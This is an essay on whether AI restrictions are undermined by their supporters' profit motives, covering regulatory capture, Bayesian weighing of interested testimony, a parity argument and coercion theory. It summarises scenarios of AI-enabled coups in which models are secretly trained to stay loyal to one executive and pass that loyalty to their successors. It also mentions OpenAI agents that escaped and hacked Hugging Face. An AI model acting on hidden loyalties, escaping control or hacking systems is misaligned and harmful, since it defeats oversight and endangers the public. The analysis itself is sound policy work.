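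The reader who brought up the English Civil War thinks that people can be expected to defend themselves when they have no other recourse. In some countries they may have none. In the United States, opponents of AI development can campaign, vote and sue. Seven months after the attack on Altman's home, the four nonprofits filed their suit for a halt in the same city. They may lose, but they were able to take their case to court.

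## Does it count against a restriction that its supporters may profit from it?

The four nonprofits that sued in San Francisco have no AI systems to sell. But some of the best-known calls for restrictions in 2026 came from the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose companies could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on how legislators write the rules. According to the motive objection, this makes the rules suspect. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies in other industries have often profited from regulation.

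### How an industry acquires regulation

Many economists once assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, for instance from monopolies. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

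Stigler listed four things that an industry might want from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, limits on substitute products, and help in fixing prices. American airlines got barriers to new competitors. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated them, approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

Voters put up with this partly because each loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and gives the money to five companies. Each company gains $100 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, but few people will write to a senator over $5. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

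Stigler overstated his conclusion, as a critical essay in ProMarket says. Congress ended the board's control of fares and routes in 1978, although most of the large airlines wanted to keep it. Stigler's Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman prefers a milder version, in which even rules that make people safer can favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view. The trials that American regulators require are easier for a big drug company to afford than for a small one, and many small banks closed under the rules that Congress wrote after the 2008 financial crisis.

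### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how this happens, using the example of American states that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to help them get elected.

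The bootleggers' profits do not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. But such an alliance can distort the details of a law. In the late 1970s American environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and mining companies in the eastern states wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. The resulting rules in effect made new power stations install expensive equipment to clean their smoke even if they burned cleaner western coal, so they had much less reason to buy it. The environmentalists were right about the smoke, but a simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper.

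The investor Marc Andreessen brought Yandle's terms into the AI debate in June 2023 with his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had told the Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. Andreessen's Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from free, openly published models. He was also suspicious of researchers and activists whose salaries depend on the fear. He thought the bootleggers usually win such campaigns and the Baptists end up disappointed. He also argued at length that the dangers were imaginary, so his case did not rely on motives alone.

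### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, directed this accusation at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

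The suspicion returned in June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In it, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to slow down too if the other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

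Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, at a valuation of $965 billion. Some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to excite interest in the shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed to the timing. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, questioned whether Anthropic sincerely wanted advice from outsiders. It also doubted that a pause could work, because rival states would not trust one another enough.

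The timing is weak evidence against their sincerity, because Anthropic's leaders had been giving similar warnings for years. But their promise to slow down is also weak evidence for it. Anthropic would have to keep the promise only if its competitors in several countries agreed to stop, and few people expected them to. Nolan adds that in February the company had dropped an earlier promise not to train a system without a guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer said it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors carried on.

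Others in the industry soon made similar requests. OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to support an international system for slowing AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the proposal was not just one company's trick against its rivals. But OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public, and leading companies can share an interest in keeping newcomers out.

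Sacks repeated his charge on a podcast in August, and Kahn (2026) describes the long argument on X that followed in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks predicted that AI models would have to queue for approval, as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV. Kahn replies that San Francisco restaurants face more rules than AI companies do at the federal level, and that the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. He concedes that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, which is Peltzman's point.

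Someone who worries about capture, where companies have too much influence over a law, can ask for a better law instead of opposing regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who would gain from the rules?

In his accusation, Sacks makes one claim about what Anthropic's leaders want and another about what their proposals would do, and the second is easier to check.

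Much of the cost of following a rule is the same for companies of any size. Suppose every new model needs a test that costs $10 million. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in yearly revenue by August 2026, so the test would cost it less than 0.02% of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would have to spend 20%. Without an exemption for small companies, such a rule would help Anthropic even if nobody there wanted it to.

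Amodei's main reply is that the laws he supports contain exemptions. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he says that SB 53, California's reporting law, exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption. He adds that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic could want start-ups to buy its models without wanting them to train their own.

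According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, but some apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever their revenue. Amodei therefore went slightly too far when he wrote, in the argument on X, that the law completely exempts companies below its threshold. But very few small companies can afford a training run that large, so the law still does little to keep newcomers out.

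Amodei also said that Anthropic had asked for stricter tests on the most capable models than on less capable ones. This would burden Anthropic more than a competitor trying to catch up.

The capture charge is more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that wants approval to be so expensive that cheap copies of its medicines can't reach the market. Anthropic replied in July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (Willison 2026), and Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for them.

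But even a rule that never mentions open models, such as the power to block or reverse releases that Amodei wants the government to have, may affect them more than closed ones. A company that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off if it fails a test, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An honest official would therefore have to be more careful before allowing an open model's release. Companies that keep their models closed, including Anthropic, would gain from this caution, though there is also a good reason for it. Since both the companies that would profit and the people worried about safety want the same rule here, knowing who profits isn't enough to tell whether the rule is good.

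A slowdown is harder to judge. Suppose five companies each plan to spend $50 billion on new models, mainly to win customers from one another. If they all agree to spend half as much, each might keep its market share and save $25 billion. Governments ban many agreements between competitors for this sort of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses how these antitrust laws might prevent a joint pause in AI development.

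The savings would not last if other companies could use the pause to catch up. Amodei said in August that his preferred version would slow only the very best models, which would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers. A month later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no leading company would lose ground to another. Still, he cannot answer people who suspect his motives by saying the policy would hurt the leading companies if he also tells people worried about the cost that it would not.

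### Which way AI companies have lobbied

Until recently most AI companies lobbied against regulation, which is not what one would expect if they wanted it because it kept competitors out.

In 2023, *Time* magazine found from official documents that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to weaken their draft AI Act while Altman was publicly asking for regulation. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes. Amodei had mixed feelings about the bill because he thought its precise tests would quickly go out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic eventually said the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed the costs, but the governor vetoed it.

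SB 53, the milder law that followed, divided the companies again. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to the governor, without naming the bill, to warn against rules that might drive start-ups out of California. OpenAI's former head of policy research said the letter was full of "misleading garbage", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Anthropic also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 to one.

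Political donations show a similar split. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and opposed state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Federal lobbying records are less informative, because companies must report which subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, OpenAI less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million.

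Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of capture. The experts mainly worried that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. This is also capture, but the reason for suspicion is very different from the one Sacks gives. If companies mostly use their power to weaken laws, the public should worry at least as much about the restrictions legislators leave out as about the ones they pass.

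Anthropic's position is also hard to explain by its size alone. OpenAI was larger in 2025 and would have gained at least as much from rules that kept newcomers out, yet it resisted them. A defender of Sacks could answer that SB 53 required unusually little change from Anthropic, which already published its safety procedures, and that a company can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more. That may well have been part of the attraction, but it would be a small benefit for a company that says it wants much stricter laws.

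In any case, Stigler's picture of well-organised producers facing scattered consumers doesn't fit this dispute well, because rich and well-organised companies and investors are on both sides.

Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with a few congressional offices, and it leaked in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants stricter AI laws, makes the opposite complaint to Sacks's in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), objecting that the bill was much too weak. It would have replaced some state laws and required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to block the model first and argue about it afterwards. He suspects that Anthropic was protecting its business.

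Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that such a strong power needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that parts of the draft needed improving. There are good reasons to make officials go to court before they shut something down, so the draft does not prove bad faith. But a private draft is usually better evidence of what a company will settle for than a public essay, and this draft was softer than Amodei's essays had led people to expect. It also raises a question of legitimacy, because most opponents could not read or answer it until it leaked. Companies and campaigners often give legislators draft laws, and legislators can use them without losing their independence, provided that opponents can read the text and answer it before the vote.

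### When is a motive evidence?

Suppose a locksmith tells a woman that her front door is easy to break into. He wants to sell her a new lock, but the old one may still be bad. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a claim is false because of its source.

A locksmith who tells a homeowner that her lock is weak may profit from replacing it. His motive matters if she has to take his word for it, but not if he shows her by opening the door with a plastic card. Similarly, anyone can examine an argument published by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and his wealth is irrelevant to whether it is sound. But when he says that unreleased models have alarmed him, outsiders have to decide how far to trust him, and his financial interest is relevant to that decision.

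Probability theory shows how much his word should count. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that a certain AI rule is needed. She believes a company would call for the rule with probability 0.9 if it were needed, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because the rule would also hurt the company's competitors. The company calls for it. The chance that the rule is needed and the company calls for it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that the rule is not needed and the company calls for it anyway is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. So the probability that the rule is needed is now

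0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

The company's call has raised her estimate only from 50% to 60%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, which is how much likelier the call is if the rule is needed than if it isn't. The table shows other cases, using invented figures.

| What the company does | Probability if the rule is needed | Probability if it is not | Chance that the rule is needed, starting from 50% |
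|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for a rule it would want anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Calls for a rule that may help it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Does not call for a rule that may help it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Calls for a rule that would cost it a lot | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |

In the first row, the company's motive makes its testimony worthless, but the chance is still 50%. To lower it, the critic would have to show that the company is more likely to ask for the rule when it is unnecessary than when it is needed. So a company's greed can make its support for a restriction worthless as evidence, but it does not normally give us a reason to think the restriction is a bad idea.

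The last row shows why people trust statements against interest. American courts usually refuse to hear what someone said outside the courtroom. They make an exception for some statements that went against the speaker's own interests, if the speaker can no longer testify, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them.

Some of the most persuasive statements by AI companies are those that hurt the company making them. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, it gave material to European regulators and to the lawyers who are now suing it. OpenAI deserves somewhat less credit because Hugging Face knew about the attack and could have disclosed it. But nobody would invent such an incident to keep start-ups out of the market.

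The same discount applies to the critics. Investors in AI start-ups would lose money under many of the proposed rules, so we would expect them to oppose those rules whether or not the rules are needed.

### Warnings from people with nothing to gain

If company testimony is so weak, one can leave it out and ask who else is worried. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without ties to the big companies are as concerned as the people who run them. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

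Alexander also points to people who gave up money. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology's dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The researcher Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

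These people could be mistaken. Former employees may share the assumptions of the companies they left, and someone who now works for a campaign group has a new job to protect, as Andreessen would point out. But their warnings are not a plan to keep small companies out of the market. So even someone who believes that Amodei is entirely cynical can have good evidence that AI is dangerous.

Amodei's own history makes complete cynicism unlikely. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, he discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a debate, a record of which Alexander found. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped AI companies could cooperate on safety instead of racing. It is unlikely that he took up the subject in 2013, before he worked in the industry, in order to capture a regulator in 2026. Albergotti, a technology editor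 with long experience of corporate publicity, also judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and Clark were not faking their concern.

This is a good answer to the claim that the fear is fake, but it does not rule out capture. People easily believe that what helps them also helps everyone else. The coal miners may honestly have thought that cleaning the smoke was the best way to clean the air. Legislators therefore need to look at what a rule would do, even if they are sure that its supporters are sincere.

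### A test to set in advance

Critics can make the motive objection useful by saying, before they see a proposal, what a sincere one would look like. For AI, a reasonable list might be:

1. The heaviest duties fall on the most capable models, including those of the company that proposes the rule.
2. Companies too small to create the danger are exempt, and challengers can catch up.
3. The company does not choose or control the people who test its models.
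4. The company accepts some of the cost before the law forces its competitors to do the same.
5. The company goes on supporting the rule if legislators remove the parts that favour it.

Anthropic's record on this list is mixed. SB 53 meets the first two conditions fairly well. The leaked bill seems to fail the third, since Mowshowitz says the developer would pick its own evaluator. On the fourth, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise about training, but in September it committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, without waiting for other companies. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei named as an example of such an evaluator. Nobody will know whether Anthropic meets the fifth condition until Congress amends a bill that Anthropic supports.

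Sacks has proposed a test of his own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace liability for dangerous products. This is much better than calling them greedy, because he specifies what they would have to do to prove him wrong. But part of the test is unfair, because companies that agreed to slow down without an exemption might be breaking the law. Subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. A fairer test would let companies ask for an exemption that covers only safety measures, with public officials in the room.

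Critics have accused Anthropic of supporting strict rules because they would crush small competitors, and of supporting a weak bill because it would leave Anthropic alone. They have called its wish for a joint slowdown a cartel and its refusal to stop alone hypocrisy. Different people made these accusations, and each may have been right about the proposal in question. But a critic who would have made some such accusation whatever Anthropic proposed is like the company in the first row of the table. He would say the same thing whether or not the proposal was sincere, so his accusation gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

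## What follows if AI is judged by the same suspicion?

The parity argument is that anyone who applies a standard of suspicion to restrictions on AI must also apply it to AI and its developers. Someone who rejects a restriction because companies or officials may profit from it is choosing between two policies but looking closely at only one. Without the restriction, a few companies go on building systems that may endanger everyone, largely to gain money and influence.

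### The argument in premises

In full, it runs as follows:

1. We should reject anything that someone can truthfully describe as serving the powerful at other people's expense.
2. Someone can truthfully describe restrictions on AI in this way, since they may protect large companies and enlarge the state.
3. Someone can truthfully describe unrestricted AI development in this way, since a few companies expose everyone to a risk in order to gain wealth and control.
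4. Therefore, we should reject both.

Critics of restrictions usually end their argument at the second premise. But a country either limits AI development or doesn't, so a standard that rules out both options leaves it with no possible policy.

This leaves the critic three options. One is to drop the standard, and there are good reasons to do so. Almost any institution looks bad if the description picks out only its worst features, as the noncentral fallacy also shows. A hospital can be described as earning money from sick people, and a school as paying its teachers with taxes taken from people who have no children. But a critic who drops the standard must also drop the objection to restrictions, which depends on it.

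The critic could instead reject both restrictions and private AI, and look for an alternative. Schneier and Sanders, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, praise Apertus, a model that Swiss universities and public agencies built on publicly owned computers. Such a model offers an alternative to buying AI from a large company, but a cynic could describe it as officials spending other people's money. Building public models also doesn't settle whether the law should limit the private companies that keep developing AI.

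The remaining way out is to find a relevant difference, something that makes suspicion fair towards restrictions and unfair towards AI developers.

*AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, an essay in the magazine Compact, directs a similar argument at supporters of free markets. They oppose regulation because they fear an all-powerful state, yet many people in the AI industry expect their technology to make something like a world government possible. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration who calls himself a classical liberal, has written that he distrusts "top-down projects to remake the world", including libertarian ones. The essayist thinks leaving AI companies alone amounts to such a project.

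Ball answered that he does not expect a single power to rule the world. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when much was done to people rather than by them, although it turned out for the better. Defending AI by its results is reasonable, but it means giving up the first premise, because it allows that something forced on people for other people's profit may still be good. Supporters of a restriction can then defend the restriction by its results too.

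### How a small group could seize power

Some evidence for the cynical description of AI comes from the people who run the companies. In February 2026 Dario Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier he had ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could try to brainwash. These statements deserve some weight because they go against his own interest, but they are evidence that the companies could abuse their power, not that they intend to.

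Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how someone might use such an opportunity to take over a country. Even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight for them, officials have to carry out their orders, and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. If AI could do all their jobs, a leader would no longer need their support. Forethought describes three dangers:

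1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, so they sometimes carry out his illegal orders.
2. **Secret loyalty.** A chief executive replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until the army unknowingly buys robots that will obey him in a coup.
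3. **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They may not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Secret loyalty is technically plausible because researchers have already built AI models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, a chief executive could have an obedient AI research staff long before any army had robots that could match its soldiers.

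Forethought counts heads of state and military officers, as well as company leaders, among the likely coup plotters, so its analysis supports suspicion of governments too. Forethought recommends laws that make developers check their models for secret loyalties, but it warns against centralizing AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. A licensing system that left only one developer in business could therefore make a coup easier.

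### The price of watching everyone

Surveillance is a nearer danger. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the dispute in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), pointing out that the United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras but nowhere near enough people to watch them.

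Patel estimates the cost of having AI watch them instead. One picture every ten seconds comes to about 3.2 million pictures a year from each camera. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image. At his assumed 1,000 tokens per picture and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera costs about $315 a year, and all of them cost roughly $30 billion. He also assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. The table compares this with a much slower fall in price.

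| Year | Cost if the price falls tenfold each year | Cost if the price halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| 2028 | $300 million | $7.5 billion |
| 2029 | $30 million | $3.8 billion |
| 2030 | $3 million | $1.9 billion |

The estimate leaves out a good deal. Many of the cameras belong to shops and homeowners, and a government would have to get access to them, connect them and pay people to act on what the AI found. But even if the price fell at the slower rate, the AI itself would soon cost very little by federal government standards.

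The law protects personal data from the government less than many Americans probably assume. Patel overstates the point in saying that people have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks, phone companies and email providers, since in 2018 the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant for long records of a phone's location. But agencies can buy a great deal of other personal data without a warrant, and until now they have lacked the staff to go through it all.

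People inside the industry share the worry. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), a blog post from inside OpenAI about the company's deal with the Pentagon, proposes tracking the mass collection and analysis of people's data as a risk, like cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Patel thinks AI amplifies whatever power people already have, and a government already has a monopoly on violence. Someone who opposes AI restrictions mainly out of fear of the state therefore also has a reason to worry about unrestricted AI. Patel expects freely available models to catch up with those of the leading companies within about a year, so those companies' refusal to help the government would not protect people for long. He wants laws against governments using AI for surveillance, but he opposes giving the state broad powers over AI companies.

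### Does force also protect the developers?

The American legal scholar Robert Hale argued that ordinary business is backed by force, whereas people who raise the enforcement objection tend to picture AI development as peaceful until the police arrive to enforce a cap. His paper *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviews a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that it also stops people who use no force. A man who picks up someone else's bag of peanuts hurts nobody, but the law forbids him to eat them until he has paid the owner five cents. Hale considered this payment as compulsory as a tax on tobacco, since in both cases the buyer can avoid paying only by going without.

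Hale's argument fits AI companies well. A trained model is a file that a computer can copy. If an employee copied it and walked out without touching anyone, the police could arrest her and a judge could send her to prison. They could do the same to a stranger who slipped into a data centre to use idle chips. So the threat of force that O'Rourke describes backs a company's control over its model as well as a cap on training.

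Hale preferred to use the word "coercive" without moral judgement, and he did not conclude that property is wrong. "To call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it," he wrote. His argument is still awkward for people who defend free markets as a system without coercion. In *The Assault that Failed*, Richard Epstein, who counts himself among the defenders of laissez-faire, calls Hale a long-standing thorn in their side.

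Hale goes too far when he says that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials leaves the amount of constraint unchanged. This may be roughly true when a state takes over an AI company and keeps it running. But under a cap on training, the owner loses a freedom that nobody else gains. The law already stopped everyone else from training a model on the owner's chips, and the cap stops the owner too. Supporters of the cap have to justify this extra prohibition.

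Hale's idea of coercion is also very broad. By his reasoning, a woman coerces a dying patient by refusing to give up a kidney the patient needs, because the law forbids a surgeon to take it without her consent. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Are Markets Coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that if coercion is everywhere, we cannot use the concept to identify which arrangements deserve criticism. He accepts that property involves coercion but asks how much each case matters, which depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. By this measure, a compute cap that leaves companies free to sell their existing models is mild coercion, while a law that let the police inspect everyone's home computer would be much worse.

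### The libertarian answer

Libertarians have a better answer to Hale than denying that the police protect property. Reason's *Property and Force* contains an exchange between Matt Bruenig and Sheldon Richman. Bruenig imagines walking onto land that a libertarian claims to own. He touches nobody, but the owner calls the police to remove him. Bruenig concludes that libertarians support starting violence, although they say they oppose it. If they answer that the trespasser started it, he thinks their argument is circular, because they define aggression by who owns the land and then justify ownership by saying that the owner has not been aggressive.

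Richman replies that a person's right to land comes from being the first to work land that nobody owned, not from the rule against aggression, and that people need secure possessions to live well. He borrows an example from the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. If you see one man take a watch from another, you can't tell which of them is the thief until you know whose watch it is. A man who takes back his own watch is defending his property, and police officers who take it back for him are defending it too. On this view, enforcing a just title with proportionate force is not aggression.

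This answers the charge of circularity, and most people would probably agree with Richman about the watch. But it protects AI companies only if they hold their property justly, and Richman himself says that wealth obtained through government privilege is not justly held. The companies mostly bought their chips in ordinary sales, but they trained their models partly on books and pictures without the owners' consent, and many of these owners have sued. That is a reason to pay the owners, but not by itself a reason to stop training.

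A perfect property title would not settle the matter either. As Nozick remarked, owning a knife does not give you the right to leave it in someone's chest. Supporters of a cap can use Richman's answer. If people have a right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death, officers who stop a dangerous training run are defending that right, just as they defend the rights of the watch's owner. The dispute is then about what the developer and the public are each entitled to, and neither side can settle it by pointing out that the other relies on the police.

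### Are companies different from states?

The most obvious difference is that companies trade with people who agree to it, while states compel them. When the economist Daniel Klein asked supporters of a higher minimum wage whether minimum-wage laws are coercive, more than half of the 95 who answered said the law was not coercive in any significant sense. In Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007), Klein replies that if a neighbour imposed such a rule on employers, everyone would call it coercion. In a response also published by Cato Unbound, the legal philosopher Liam Murphy says he thinks the concept is too indeterminate for there to be a right answer, because people disagree along political lines about how to use it.

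Klein is surely right that a cap compels developers, and its supporters should say so. But customers' consent does not cover everyone a company endangers. Customers' agreement to buy steel does not mean that the steelworks' neighbours have agreed to breathe its smoke. Similarly, an escaped AI system could harm a farmer who has never used a chatbot. Consent is a good answer to the charge that AI companies exploit their customers, but it does not answer the third premise, that they endanger strangers.

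States also have armies, police and prisons, which AI companies lack. In the dispute over surveillance, the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business, but Anthropic could make no comparable threat in return. This is a strong reason to watch governments more closely than companies today, but AI may reduce this difference in power. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Patel accepts that if only one entity could build robot armies, and it might use them to take over the world, that entity should not be a private company. He does not expect this to happen, because he thinks AI will have many competing suppliers. He and people who want more state control therefore disagree partly about how the market will develop.

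Private ownership does not make power harmless either. Rothbard imagined a king who, facing a revolt by libertarians, divides the whole country between himself and eleven relatives and then dissolves his government. The twelve new owners charge rent instead of taxes. Rothbard thought the rebels should refuse to pay, because the king had no just title to the land. Similarly, a company that had seized control of a country could not defend its rule by saying that it owned the robots, even if it had paid for them all.

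Markets are also easier to leave than states. Rothbard thought "coercion" should mean physical violence, and the Mises Institute reproduces his argument that a nagging spouse does not coerce anyone, because the other partner is free to go. Friedrich Hayek allowed an exception for crucial services. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes him as saying that the terms someone sets for a service are not coercion so long as the service is not crucial to our existence or to what we most value.

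Most people can currently cancel a chatbot subscription or switch to a competitor far more easily than they can emigrate to escape a law. Hayek's exception could become important if people needed AI to find work or see a doctor and only one company supplied it. Competition would solve that problem, but it would not help the farmer, because nobody can leave a world in which an AI system has escaped control, whichever company built it.

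Supporters of restrictions argue that a legislature can repeal a law, while some technologies can't be recalled, such as an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Forethought also warns that a ruler who came to power with the help of AI might use it to stay in power indefinitely. When a mistake would be permanent, it makes sense to restrict AI first and relax the rules later.

This difference is real, but it gives a much weaker reason to restrict a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. Repealing a law can also take a long time, and it can't help patients who died during a delay.

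### What parity proves

Suppose a man refuses to buy a car from one dealer because the dealer would profit from the sale, and then buys one from another dealer. His wife points out that the second dealer profits too. She has shown that he had a bad reason for his choice, but he may still have bought the better car, or both cars may have been bad and he should have bought neither.

The parity argument works the same way. It refutes the position of people who are suspicious of restrictions but not of developers, since no difference between companies and states puts developers entirely above suspicion. But it does not show that any restriction is justified. An opponent of a cap can accept this argument and reply that the danger is small, or that too many people would die because of the delay, and supporters then have to answer with evidence.

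People who accept the cynical description of AI still need to say which of the problems it describes a restriction would fix. Schneier and Sanders distinguish problems with the technology from problems with who controls it. In their example, an AI assistant for doctors could give each doctor more time with patients, or let a practice fire four of its five doctors and give the remaining one five times as many patients. They oppose slowing AI down and would rather tax the companies' profits and enforce antitrust law strictly. These measures would spread wealth and power more widely, but they would not make an uncontrollable system safer, and a publicly owned system could also escape human control. A cap on training could reduce that danger but leave today's leading companies as rich and powerful as before.

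Supporters of restrictions who fear that a chief executive could use AI to seize power also have to ask whether the officials who would license it or switch it off could do the same. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no one person, including the head of state, direct enough of it to stage a coup.

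## Would governments misuse the power to restrict AI?

Officials who can take a dangerous AI model off the market can also remove one that merely annoys them. A law that restricts AI may outlast the government that passes it, so its supporters have to consider how the worst plausible president would use it. Some evidence comes from 2026, when the American government twice used strong legal powers against the same company, Anthropic.

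### Patel's argument from vague terms

In the essay he read on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel criticises the laws proposed by people worried about AI. These rely on terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" (roughly, the risk that an AI system will act on its own against people's wishes). Patel thinks the terms are so vague that a law built on them would hand "a fully loaded bazooka" to a future leader who wanted more power.

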